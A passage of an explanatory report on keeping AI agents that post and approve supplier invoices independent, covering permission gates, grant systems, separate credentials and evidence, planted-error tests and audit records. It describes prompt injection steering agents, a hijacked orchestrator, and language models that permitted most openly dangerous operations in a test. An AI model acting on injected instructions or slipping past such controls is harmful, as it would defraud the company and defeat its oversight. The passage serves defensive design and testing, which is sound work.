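The three language models judged a smaller sample of 150 cases, five times each, so their results are not directly comparable with the gate's. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, even at the setting that minimises randomness. The gate's fixed rules give the same verdict on an action whichever model proposes it.

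Jing's scoring makes the models look worse than they might be in practice. It counts requests for approval, including the gate's, as permission because it assumes the agent would approve its own request. But the models were instructed to ask, so a model could follow its instructions and still fail the test. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in 32.7% of all its calls, and its 100% result probably includes some of those.

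The scoring fits a company whose orchestrator automatically approves whatever the posting agent requests. The models' results would probably have been better with an approver that could refuse, but Jing did not test this.

### Grants and separate powers in L3M

Jing's gate limits individual actions. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that also limits which powers agents can give one another. L3M is the software that runs the agents. Each agent has a grant, a record of what it may do, which the agent cannot write to. A person issues the first grant. When an agent creates another, the new agent's grant cannot exceed its creator's, and no agent can issue a grant to itself.

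The researchers proved these rules only for the checks in L3M's own code, not for the whole system, using Lean, a programming language that can verify mathematical proofs. The proofs assume that nobody gives an agent L3M's widest permission, which would let it run commands outside the sandbox and might let it change its own grant.

L3M can also separate writing a program from running it. A builder agent writes and compiles the program but is not allowed to run it. A runner agent can run the program but cannot change it, and it receives the program with a hash that identifies the exact version. If a prompt injection makes the builder produce a harmful program, the builder cannot run it, but the runner might if the agent that created them both passes the program on. Compiling can itself run code, so the builder needs a sandbox too.

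L3M bars every agent from granting itself authority, but users have to set up the separation between builder and runner themselves. A company could likewise give one invoice agent permission to post and the other permission to approve, or give one agent both permissions.

An agent cannot pass on a power it lacks, so an orchestrator that creates both a posting agent and an approving agent must have both powers itself. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator could then use both, even though each of the other agents has only one. The company could avoid this by having different people issue the two agents' grants directly.

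A person can also approve a build file in L3M, which records the file's hash. Any edit cancels the approval, but an unchanged file can run repeatedly. This is fine for a build file, but approval of an invoice also needs to be limited to one payment.

L3M also uses a second language model to review risky actions. The reviewer has no tools, but by default it may run on the same model as the agent. Eisenach and colleagues do not treat it as a security boundary. They rely instead on the limits in each agent's grant, which still hold if the reviewer makes a mistake.

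These limits reduced the work that agents could finish. On 37 computer tasks with three attempts each, agents solved 41.7% when they could run shell commands without review and 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. Having a second model review shell commands increased model calls by about 85% but made no clear difference to the number of tasks solved.

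### Write access and judgement

In both designs, the separation depends on where each role runs and what it can change. The gate still applies if the agent ignores its instructions, and L3M's builder cannot run a program just because a prompt injection tells it to. For the invoice, the approving agent's instructions, rules and record of decisions would have to be outside the reach of both the posting agent and the orchestrator. If only the posting agent were kept out, the orchestrator could still rewrite the approver's instructions.

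The evidence is limited because Jing, a single independent researcher, built the system, wrote the tests and ran them on one Windows computer. Collusion between agents was out of scope, so the results do not show whether an initiator and an approver would make the same mistake or help each other get around the rules. Under AuthorityLens, the gate would not count as a participant, so when it allows an action without asking anyone, the agent that proposed the action has still acted alone.

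The gate's fixed rules also cannot establish whether an invoice is genuine. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a similar problem with the company's toolkit, which does not detect false content in a request that the policy permits. The toolkit also does not detect a harmful series of steps if the policy allows each one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the reviewer the combined effect of the earlier steps and the next action.

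If the rules let the posting agent update a supplier's bank details and submit invoices that match them, the agent could enter the thief's account number on Monday and submit the $48,000 invoice on Tuesday. The account number would match the supplier's file, so the gate would allow the payment.

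## What an independent approver agent would need

An approving agent could stop Tuesday's payment if it saw that the posting agent had changed the supplier's bank details on Monday. It would need its own access to the supplier's file and its history, and the posting agent must not be able to block that access.

Suppose the company starts with one orchestrator that signs in as both agents and gives them the same summary of the $48,000 invoice. The company then removes the shared dependencies one at a time.

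### Separate credentials and administrators

The company first gives each agent its own credential, server and administrator. In Entra, this means two blueprints with different owners, so that someone who steals one credential or owns one blueprint can't sign in as both agents.

COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing bodies, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) also advises companies to separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output. A controller who reviews the approving agent's decisions should therefore not be able to edit that agent's settings.

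*Control 2.8*, an unofficial guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's software, applies separation of duties to the people who build agents. It requires different people to create, review, approve and deploy each customer-facing agent. It also warns that role checks based on user groups may not cover software accounts, which can sign in without belonging to any group. A rule that bars everyone in the "posting" group from approving invoices could therefore fail to bar the posting agent.

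Someone with control over the whole directory may still be able to add credentials to both accounts. The orchestrator also decides whether the approver runs and what it reads.

### An approver that the payment system calls

Next, the company takes the approver out of the orchestrator's workflow:

1. The posting agent enters the invoice, and the accounting system holds the payment.
2. The accounting system sends the invoice's record number to the approving agent.
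3. The approving agent replies under its own account.
4. The accounting system checks that the approval covers this exact amount, supplier and account number, then pays once.

If the approver does not reply, the invoice stays unpaid. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, likewise recommends denying actions by default when the approval system fails.

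The orchestrator can no longer skip the approver or choose a more lenient one. The accounting system should also limit how often the posting agent can resubmit a refused invoice. If the approver misses 10% of bad invoices and each decision is independent, a bad invoice has a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls* recommends strict retry limits for failed agent tasks, with a quarantine path for investigation. The company could apply the same controls to refused invoices.

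This arrangement makes the accounting system a shared dependency, because anyone who can switch off its approval rule can pay an invoice without the approver. AWS advises companies to restrict who can start, stop or modify each workflow and to keep workflow definitions under version control. COSO warns that routing rules can violate separation of duties, and recommends simulating each change and having several people approve it. If someone proposed paying all invoices under $50,000 automatically, simulating the change on last month's invoices would show that the $48,000 invoice no longer reached the approver.

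### Evidence the approver fetches itself

The approver now has to decide without the orchestrator's summary. It opens the purchase order to see what the company ordered, the receipt record to see what arrived, and the supplier's file to see which account the company has paid before. It can then notice the new bank details even if the posting agent never mentions them.

This works only if the posting agent cannot write to those records. Microsoft recommends different roles or tools for reading and writing when one workflow both gathers evidence and acts on it. The approver could have read-only access to the records, while the posting agent could enter invoices but not edit supplier details. When a supplier asks to change its account, an employee would call a phone number already on file before the request. The file would keep the old account number, the date of the change and the name of the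 person who made it.

The approver can also use information about where a record came from. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, lists tracking the origin of an agent's input data as a possible area of work. With such tracking, the approver could see that the new account number in the supplier's file came only from the thief's email.

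Separate evidence does not help if the records are false at the source, such as when an employee records goods that never arrived. The approver may also have to read the original invoice, which could contain a prompt injection. IMDA recommends that agents communicate through structured fields instead of free text to make them less likely to pass on unintended instructions. The accounting system could send the amount and account number this way, but an invoice's description of the goods would still be free text.

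### Separate memory and instructions

The two agents should not share any memory that both can write to, and the approver should not read any memory the posting agent can write to. IMDA recommends limiting shared memory between agents in general. The company could go further and start the approver on each invoice with no memory of earlier ones, because text in an earlier invoice could have planted a false note there. Lasting facts about a supplier would go in the supplier's file, where each change has a date and an author. An employee would then have to record any unusual but legitimate billing habits in that file, or the approver would keep questioning them.

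A different team should also write each agent's instructions, such as accounts payable for one and internal control for the other, and neither team should be able to edit the other's. COSO recommends keeping a version history of prompts, requiring approval for changes, and planning how to undo them. These controls would help the company trace a bad rule. But if one platform team approves changes to both sets of instructions, it can still put the same bad rule in both.

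Both teams also follow the same company policy, so if the policy contains a mistake, each team may copy it into its own rules. Someone has to ask whether the policy itself is safe.

### When to use a different model

Changing the model comes last because the earlier changes prevent failures that no model can fix. A second model may help with questions of judgement, such as whether a vague description matches an order or whether a supplier's letter looks forged.

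In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use "monoculture collapse" to describe agents built on similar models failing on the same inputs. Running the approver on a different model from the posting agent may reduce this problem. They also describe "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. To reduce this bias, the company can keep the posting agent's reasoning out of the approver's input, whichever models the agents use.

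COSO lists comparing the outputs of independent models as one way to check AI, but it doesn't define how different the models must be. Models from different developers still share many errors, and a weaker checker can let more bad invoices through. The company should therefore test a new model on its own invoices before switching.

These are the effects of the six changes:

| Change | Failure it prevents | What it leaves |
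|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials and administrators | One stolen secret or one agent's owner can approve as both | Directory administrators and the orchestrator's control of the approver |
| Accounting system calls the approver | The orchestrator skips, replaces or repeatedly asks the approver | Administrators of the accounting system |
| Approver fetches its own evidence | One false summary misleads both agents | False source records and planted text |
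| No memory that both can write to | One agent's false note misleads the other | Errors in the company's permanent records |
| Different teams own the instructions | One editor or template gives both agents a bad rule | A bad company policy |
| Different model, if tests support it | Some errors that come from one model | Errors common to both models |

An employee in accounts payable and another in internal control could still conspire to pay a false invoice, just as they could without agents.

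### Planted errors

The company can measure whether the approver misses the same errors as the posting agent. COSO recommends using test populations to check an AI system's accuracy, including on unusual cases. To measure independence, testers also need to know which errors the posting agent makes.

Suppose they prepare 400 invoices, each with one planted fault, in a copy of the accounting system that cannot pay anyone. The posting agent notices 300 of the faults and misses 100. The testers then send the approver all 400 invoices with the faults still in place, including the ones the posting agent had noticed. An illustrative result might be:

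| Planted faults | Approver catches | Approver misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 that the posting agent noticed | 270 | 30 | 10% |
| 100 that the posting agent missed | 63 | 37 | 37% |

The approver missed 67 of the 400 faults, or about 17%. It missed 37 of the 100 faults in the bottom row, but would have missed only about 17 if its misses were independent of the posting agent's.

The same result gives an estimate of the share of the posting agent's errors that have a common cause:

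s = (M − m) / (1 − m) = (0.37 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.30.

M is the approver's miss rate on faults the posting agent missed, and m is the approver's miss rate on faults the posting agent caught. This calculation reverses the earlier one of how many bad invoices get paid, and uses the same assumptions.

The test needs a fairly large number of invoices. With these numbers, the gap of 27 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. With a tenth as many invoices, the margin would be about 32 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

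Some faults are hard to detect. A very good forgery might fool both agents even if they share no software, and the remedy would be better evidence, such as a call to the supplier. To find out whether a particular component caused a missed fault, testers have to change that component.

### Changing one component

The company can test the approver's independence by changing only the account number in the orchestrator's summaries of genuine invoices. If the posting agent enters the wrong number and the approver accepts it, both relied on the summary. An approver with its own evidence should reject the entry.

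Testers should count how often altering the summary makes both agents wrong. A change in the approver's answer can be a good sign, because a good approver switches from approval to refusal when the summary is altered, while a dependent one keeps approving.

The invoice testers can repeat the test with a false memory note, a bad rule in the prompt template or a different version of the model. IMDA recommends testing how one compromised agent affects others, and running tests several times because agents' behaviour varies. The testers therefore need repeated runs with the original component too. If both agents are wrong in 1% of runs before the change and 60% after it, the component is clearly a shared dependency. A result of 1% both times would show only that this change did not mislead both agents.

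This test can find only the dependencies that someone thought to test for. Planted errors can reveal others, because they may expose a high miss rate on the posting agent's own errors before anyone knows the cause.

### One person's control over both agents

For each agent, the company should also list everyone who can change its credential, code, instructions, memory, evidence or model, and everyone who can grant that access. Anyone on both agents' lists may be able to get a false invoice approved without help. The lists should include outside vendors and server administrators.

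Testers then need to try to get around the restrictions. A case study published by IMDA describes a similar test of data access at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Consultants from Knovel Engineering used seven user accounts to try to get information from business areas those accounts were not allowed to see, partly by asking indirect questions. For the invoice agents, testers could sign in as each administrator and try to edit the other agent's instructions, both directly and through the system that deploys new software.

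Access changes as people move jobs, so one check is not enough. *Control 2.8* calls for access reviews every quarter. IMDA recommends a change review after events such as a model update or a change to an agent's tools. That would be a good time to repeat the other two tests.

### Records an auditor would need

Microsoft recommends logging the agent's identity, role and permissions, what it accessed and did, the time, and any person it acted for. A common ID should connect the orchestrator's request to the tool call and the result in the other system. For uses with a significant impact, COSO adds the prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins.

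These records show what each agent did. To judge whether the approval was independent, an auditor also needs to know what the approver relied on and who could have influenced it. For each payment, the company could keep:

- the exact payment record that the approver accepted, with its hash;
- the name of the software that called the approver, and every earlier request and refusal for that invoice;
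- a copy of each record the approver opened, showing who had last changed it;
- both agents' instructions, model versions and memory at the time;
- the credential and server each agent used;
- a list of people who could change each agent on that date;
- any human override, with the person's name and reason.

The copies matter because someone may correct or falsify the supplier's file after the payment. With the records as they stood at the time, the auditor can check whether both agents got the account number from the same email. The approver's statement that it "verified the bank details" would not show where it got the number. Microsoft calls a log useless for forensics if it records only the model's response, not the underlying actions and permission checks.

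Neither agent should be able to alter these records. IMDA recommends making failure logs impossible to delete, while Booth and colleagues ask for suggestions on how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable.

How much evidence COSO expects depends on whether managers rely on the AI. For example, if a manager approves a posting using only an AI system's match between the entry and its documents, the company is relying on the system. The company should then keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and retain enough evidence to show that the control worked. If an employee repeats the match for all items or a sample, the company may need less evidence about the AI.

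### Guidance on whether two agents are two parties

COSO discusses separation between configuring an AI system and reviewing its output, but does not say whether two agents count as two parties. It leaves separation of duties in ordinary accounting systems to existing guidance. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes matching human involvement, including review, approval and separation of duties, to the risk of each use.

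NIST has not yet settled the question for agents either. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, but do not mention separation of duties. The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, is still collecting comments, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on those comments, argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, and that shared credentials create gaps in accountability.

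NIST is planning control overlays that adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. An overlay for multi-agent systems could explain how AC-5 applies to an initiator and an approver, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, lists it only as a proposed use case. The draft it offers is an outline for predictive AI. NIST renamed the project that month, so auditors may know it by its earlier name, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems.

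IMDA wants every agent to have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A posting agent and an approving agent could both meet this requirement while answering to the same supervising agent. IMDA's recommendations on identity, human oversight and testing do not explain when two agents are separate enough to check each other. IMDA also lists conflict between agents as a possible failure, such as when a customer support agent offers refunds and a revenue protection agent blocks large ones. A company that wants to separate duties may want one agent to be able to block another in this way.

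AWS covers access to the orchestrator and its workflows in the guidance described above, but does not mention separation of duties there.

Auditors of US public companies follow standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). PCAOB staff guidance refers to understanding how a company's transactions are "initiated, authorized, processed, recorded, and reported", a general requirement that does not specify whether an AI agent can be a separate authorising party. CalCPA, California's accountants' association, notes that the board's amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not specifically cover AI. Fieldguide, an audit software company, says the board has issued no AI-specific standard or staff guidance.

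The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, has not issued detailed rules to fill the gap. Thomson Reuters reported that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the commission, said in June 2026 that definitive guidance would be hard to create because AI is changing quickly. The report pointed companies to COSO's framework and the commission's existing guidance on internal control.

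### The comparison with two employees

A finance manager might object that these requirements are stricter than those for people. A clerk and a controller have the same employer, use the same accounting software and may have had the same training. Companies still treat them as two parties, and AC-5 calls for different individuals or roles, not complete independence.

The manager is right that complete independence was never required. Even after all six changes, the two agents would share an accounting system and a company policy. What matters is how easily one person or fault can determine both decisions. Someone who edits a shared prompt template can change both agents without persuading anybody, whereas either the clerk or the controller could refuse a false invoice or report it.

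Agents can also repeat the same mistake much faster than employees. Two employees who misunderstood their training may still apply it differently, or ask a colleague about a strange invoice, but agents with the same bad rule can apply it to thousands of invoices before anyone notices. COSO warns that automation can scale errors as well as efficiency.

But people don't always provide the independence this argument assumes, and a well-separated approving agent could be stricter than a busy controller. Bybit's three signers all trusted one web page, and NIST warns that people who receive too many requests may click "allow" by reflex. IMDA suggests measuring how often human reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take, since few interventions or very fast responses may mean the reviewers are approving without checking.

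The company should therefore compare the agents with the people who did the work before. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing multi-agent systems with appropriate baselines. The clerk and the controller could take the same planted-error test. If the controller missed 45% of the clerk's errors and the approving agent missed 37% of the posting agent's, the agents would let fewer honest mistakes through, provided the posting agent made no more errors than the clerk.

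That comparison would not show whether the company is protected against fraud. If one engineer can change both agents, that engineer no longer needs an accomplice to commit fraud, even if the agents make fewer mistakes than the company's staff did.

### How much separation a payment justifies

More separation costs money and can delay good payments. The company must maintain two sets of instructions, credentials and tests, and employees have to deal with invoices that the approver wrongly refuses. If two approvers must both agree and each independently refuses 2% of good invoices, about 4% of good invoices will be held up (1 − 0.98²).

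In the earlier calculation, reducing the share of errors with a common cause from 30% to 10% prevented 36 bad payments per 10,000 invoices. Suppose this costs $20,000 in upkeep and causes 100 extra false refusals, each taking $10 of staff time to resolve. The total cost is $21,000. The change pays for itself if

average loss per bad payment > $21,000 / 36 ≈ $583.

These costs are illustrative, but they show why the design may not suit every payment. It would be a poor way to prevent $30 mistakes in expense claims, but for supplier invoices, stopping the $48,000 theft alone would save more than twice its cost.

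Approval rules can consider more than the amount. In another case study from IMDA, the software company Dayos rated IT requests by how harmful a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review the work. Its agent handled about 60% of requests without an engineer and needed an engineer's approval for another 30%. Dayos did not allow it to act on the remaining 10%, which included changes to security settings.

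Payments differ in the same way. A regular supplier that receives $500 too much can deduct it from the next invoice, while a thief is unlikely to return it. The company might use these levels:

| Payment | Separation |
|---|---|
| Small payment to an account the company has paid before | Separate credentials, an approver called by the accounting system, and code that compares the records |
| Large payment to an account the company has paid before | The same protections, plus an approving agent with its own evidence, memory and instructions |
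| Any payment to a new or changed account | All of these, plus an employee who calls the supplier on an old number |

The tests would show whether a different model is worth using for large payments. The accounting system, not the orchestrator, should choose the level from its own records.

A thief could also split $48,000 into ten invoices of $4,800 to stay below a limit. The company therefore needs to limit the total paid to each account over a period, as well as each payment. IMDA describes a payroll agent at the company Terminal 3 that works under a limit on the total. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a maximum for the whole bank transfer, and protected hardware blocks anything above it. The agent cannot raise the maximum.
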